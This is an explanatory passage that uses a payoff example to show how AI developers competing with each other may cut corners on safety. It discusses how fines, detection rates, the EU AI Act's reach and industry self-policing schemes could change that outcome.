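A earns €300 million more by cutting corners if B is careful, and €100 million more if B cuts corners too. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and earn €200 million each, though each would earn €500 million if both were careful. Trust alone doesn't solve this, because if A thinks B will be careful with probability q, A expects to earn 100 + 400q million euros by being careful and 200 + 600q million by cutting corners, which is more for every value of q.

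Enforcement can change the profits. Suppose both companies face a fine of €900 million for cutting corners. What happens depends on the chance of detection:

- At 10%, the expected fine is €90 million. Cutting corners still pays, whatever the other company does.
- At 20%, the expected fine is €180 million. Cutting corners pays only if the other company is careful, so one of them is likely to do it while the other loses customers.
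- At 40%, the expected fine is €360 million. Being careful is now more profitable whatever the other company does, and both earn €500 million.

Enforcement ends the race only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cutting corners and applies to every serious competitor. If the law covered A but not B, A would be careful and earn €100 million while B earned €800 million. A would have good reason to lobby against the law or move abroad. Askell and colleagues warn that countries might compete to attract AI companies with weak rules. The AI Act partly avoids this by covering everyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based, but a developer can still gain a lead elsewhere.

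The companies must also know what counts as cutting corners, or they may wrongly suspect each other of cheating. The authorities have to act before a careless company's lead becomes permanent. A fine three years after the violation may be too late if the company has already taken its rival's customers and best researchers.

The race may be less severe than the table suggests. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's mistakes, and Askell and colleagues accept that the race would be weak if being first brought little advantage. Developers also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate. Their staff and managers often care about safety for its own sake.

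Companies can also try to police one another. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. The nuclear scheme generally has the better reputation, possibly because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. A pact among AI developers to slow down, like the one the sponsors of the state laws called for, would probably need similar support from a regulator.
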